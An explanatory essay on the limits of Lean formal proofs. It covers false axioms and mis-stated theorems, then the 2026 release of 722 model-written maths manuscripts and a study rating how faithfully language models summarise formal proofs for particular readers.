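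Readers of a Lean proof still have to look for gaps and judge whether its assumptions are true. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry", which produces a warning, or add a new assumption as an *axiom*. A command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so both are easy to find. But Lean can't check whether an added assumption is true of the world. An author could add the axiom that sea animals that come up to breathe are mammals, and another that whales are such animals. Lean would then accept a proof that whales are mammals, because the argument is valid, even though its warrant, the first axiom, is false.

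A harder task is to decide whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the prose. Here are two statements in Lean, where ℝ stands for the real numbers and ℕ for the whole numbers from 0 upwards:

```
theorem sqrt_unbounded : ∀ M : ℝ, ∃ n : ℕ, M < Real.sqrt n
theorem sqrt_unbounded : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ M : ℝ, M < Real.sqrt n
```

The first states that for every number *M* there is a whole number *n* whose square root is larger than *M*, which is what we wanted to prove. The second states that for every *n* there is an *M* smaller than √*n*. That is trivial, because *M* = √*n* − 1 always works, and it would also be true of a sequence that never exceeds 1. Lean would accept a proof of either statement under the name "sqrt_unbounded" because it doesn't check what the name means. A reader who trusted the name could therefore believe that Lean had verified the first statement when it had verified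 only the second.

Definitions can mislead in the same way. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 in ℕ. The convention is sensible for programmers, but a statement that uses subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects. In advanced subjects, a single statement can depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

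This is now a practical problem. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced OpenAI's publication, in October 2026, of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The release includes a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

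If a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument line by line. The experts who graded university-level proofs for QEDBench needed about 45 minutes for each. At that rate, one person would need about 540 hours to read all 722 manuscripts, and research papers usually take far longer. Checking a manuscript with a Lean proof is much less work, but it still requires an expert in the subject who can read Lean and compare the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the manuscript.

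A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying prose proof is correct. The two may use different arguments, and the prose may contain an invalid step even when the theorem is true. A mathematician can use the theorem without checking the prose, but someone who wants to learn the method from the manuscript still has to check each link.

### Explaining a formal proof in prose

Few people can read a formal proof, so most will depend on someone, or some model, to explain it. *ProofTeller*, a 2025 study that Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues extended in July 2026, tested how well models do this. It gave nine models proofs that logic software had produced about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The proofs were fully explicit, though not written in Lean, and averaged between 17 and 25 inferences depending on the subject. The models had to pick the key steps, summarise the reasoning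 and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a school student or a drone pilot.

To compare the choice of key steps, Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far each step lies from the conclusion. The depth of a step is the length of the longest path to it from the conclusion, and they divided this by the greatest depth in the proof:

*d* = average of (depth of chosen step / greatest depth in the proof)

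If the deepest premise is 20 steps from the conclusion and a model picks steps at depths 2, 4 and 6, then *d* is 0.2. People's choices averaged about 0.4 and ranged over nearly the whole proof. Most models chose steps much closer to the conclusion, where a proof has often replaced its specific starting facts with general categories. However, only two graduate students made the human choices, and a step near the conclusion can be the right one to mention.

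Five people rated the summaries written by four of the models and by the students. The models were given a complete and correct proof, but raters considered their summaries less faithful to it than the students' summaries. The models' average scores for faithfulness ranged from 3.76 to 4.00, while the students averaged 4.80. The models' averages for coverage varied more, from 3.65 to 4.63, and the students again averaged 4.80. The models were small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better. The study didn't count how many necessary premises the texts left out.

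In the 2026 extension, two models wrote messages of about 20 words, working either from the full proof or from only the starting premises it needs. Seven experts compared the two versions. They preferred the messages based on the full proof in 82.5% of the drone cases but only 17.5% of the biology cases, where they preferred the premises-only messages 45% of the time.

One biology message explained why a certain type of cell counts as a cancer cell line. The version based on the starting premises mentioned that the cells model glioblastoma and that glioblastoma is a cancer. The version based on the full proof called them only "cancer models", so a student couldn't see which fact made them cancer models. All five experts who rated this pair preferred the first version.

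In a drone example, the experts preferred the less detailed message, which warned of a possible crash because there was a rock ahead. The other message gave the rock's position and the drone's high speed but didn't mention a crash. The preferred message is better for a pilot in a hurry. But if the proof relied on the speed, as the other message suggests, the preferred message left out a premise. A pilot who generalised from it would expect a crash warning near every rock, however slowly the drone was flying.
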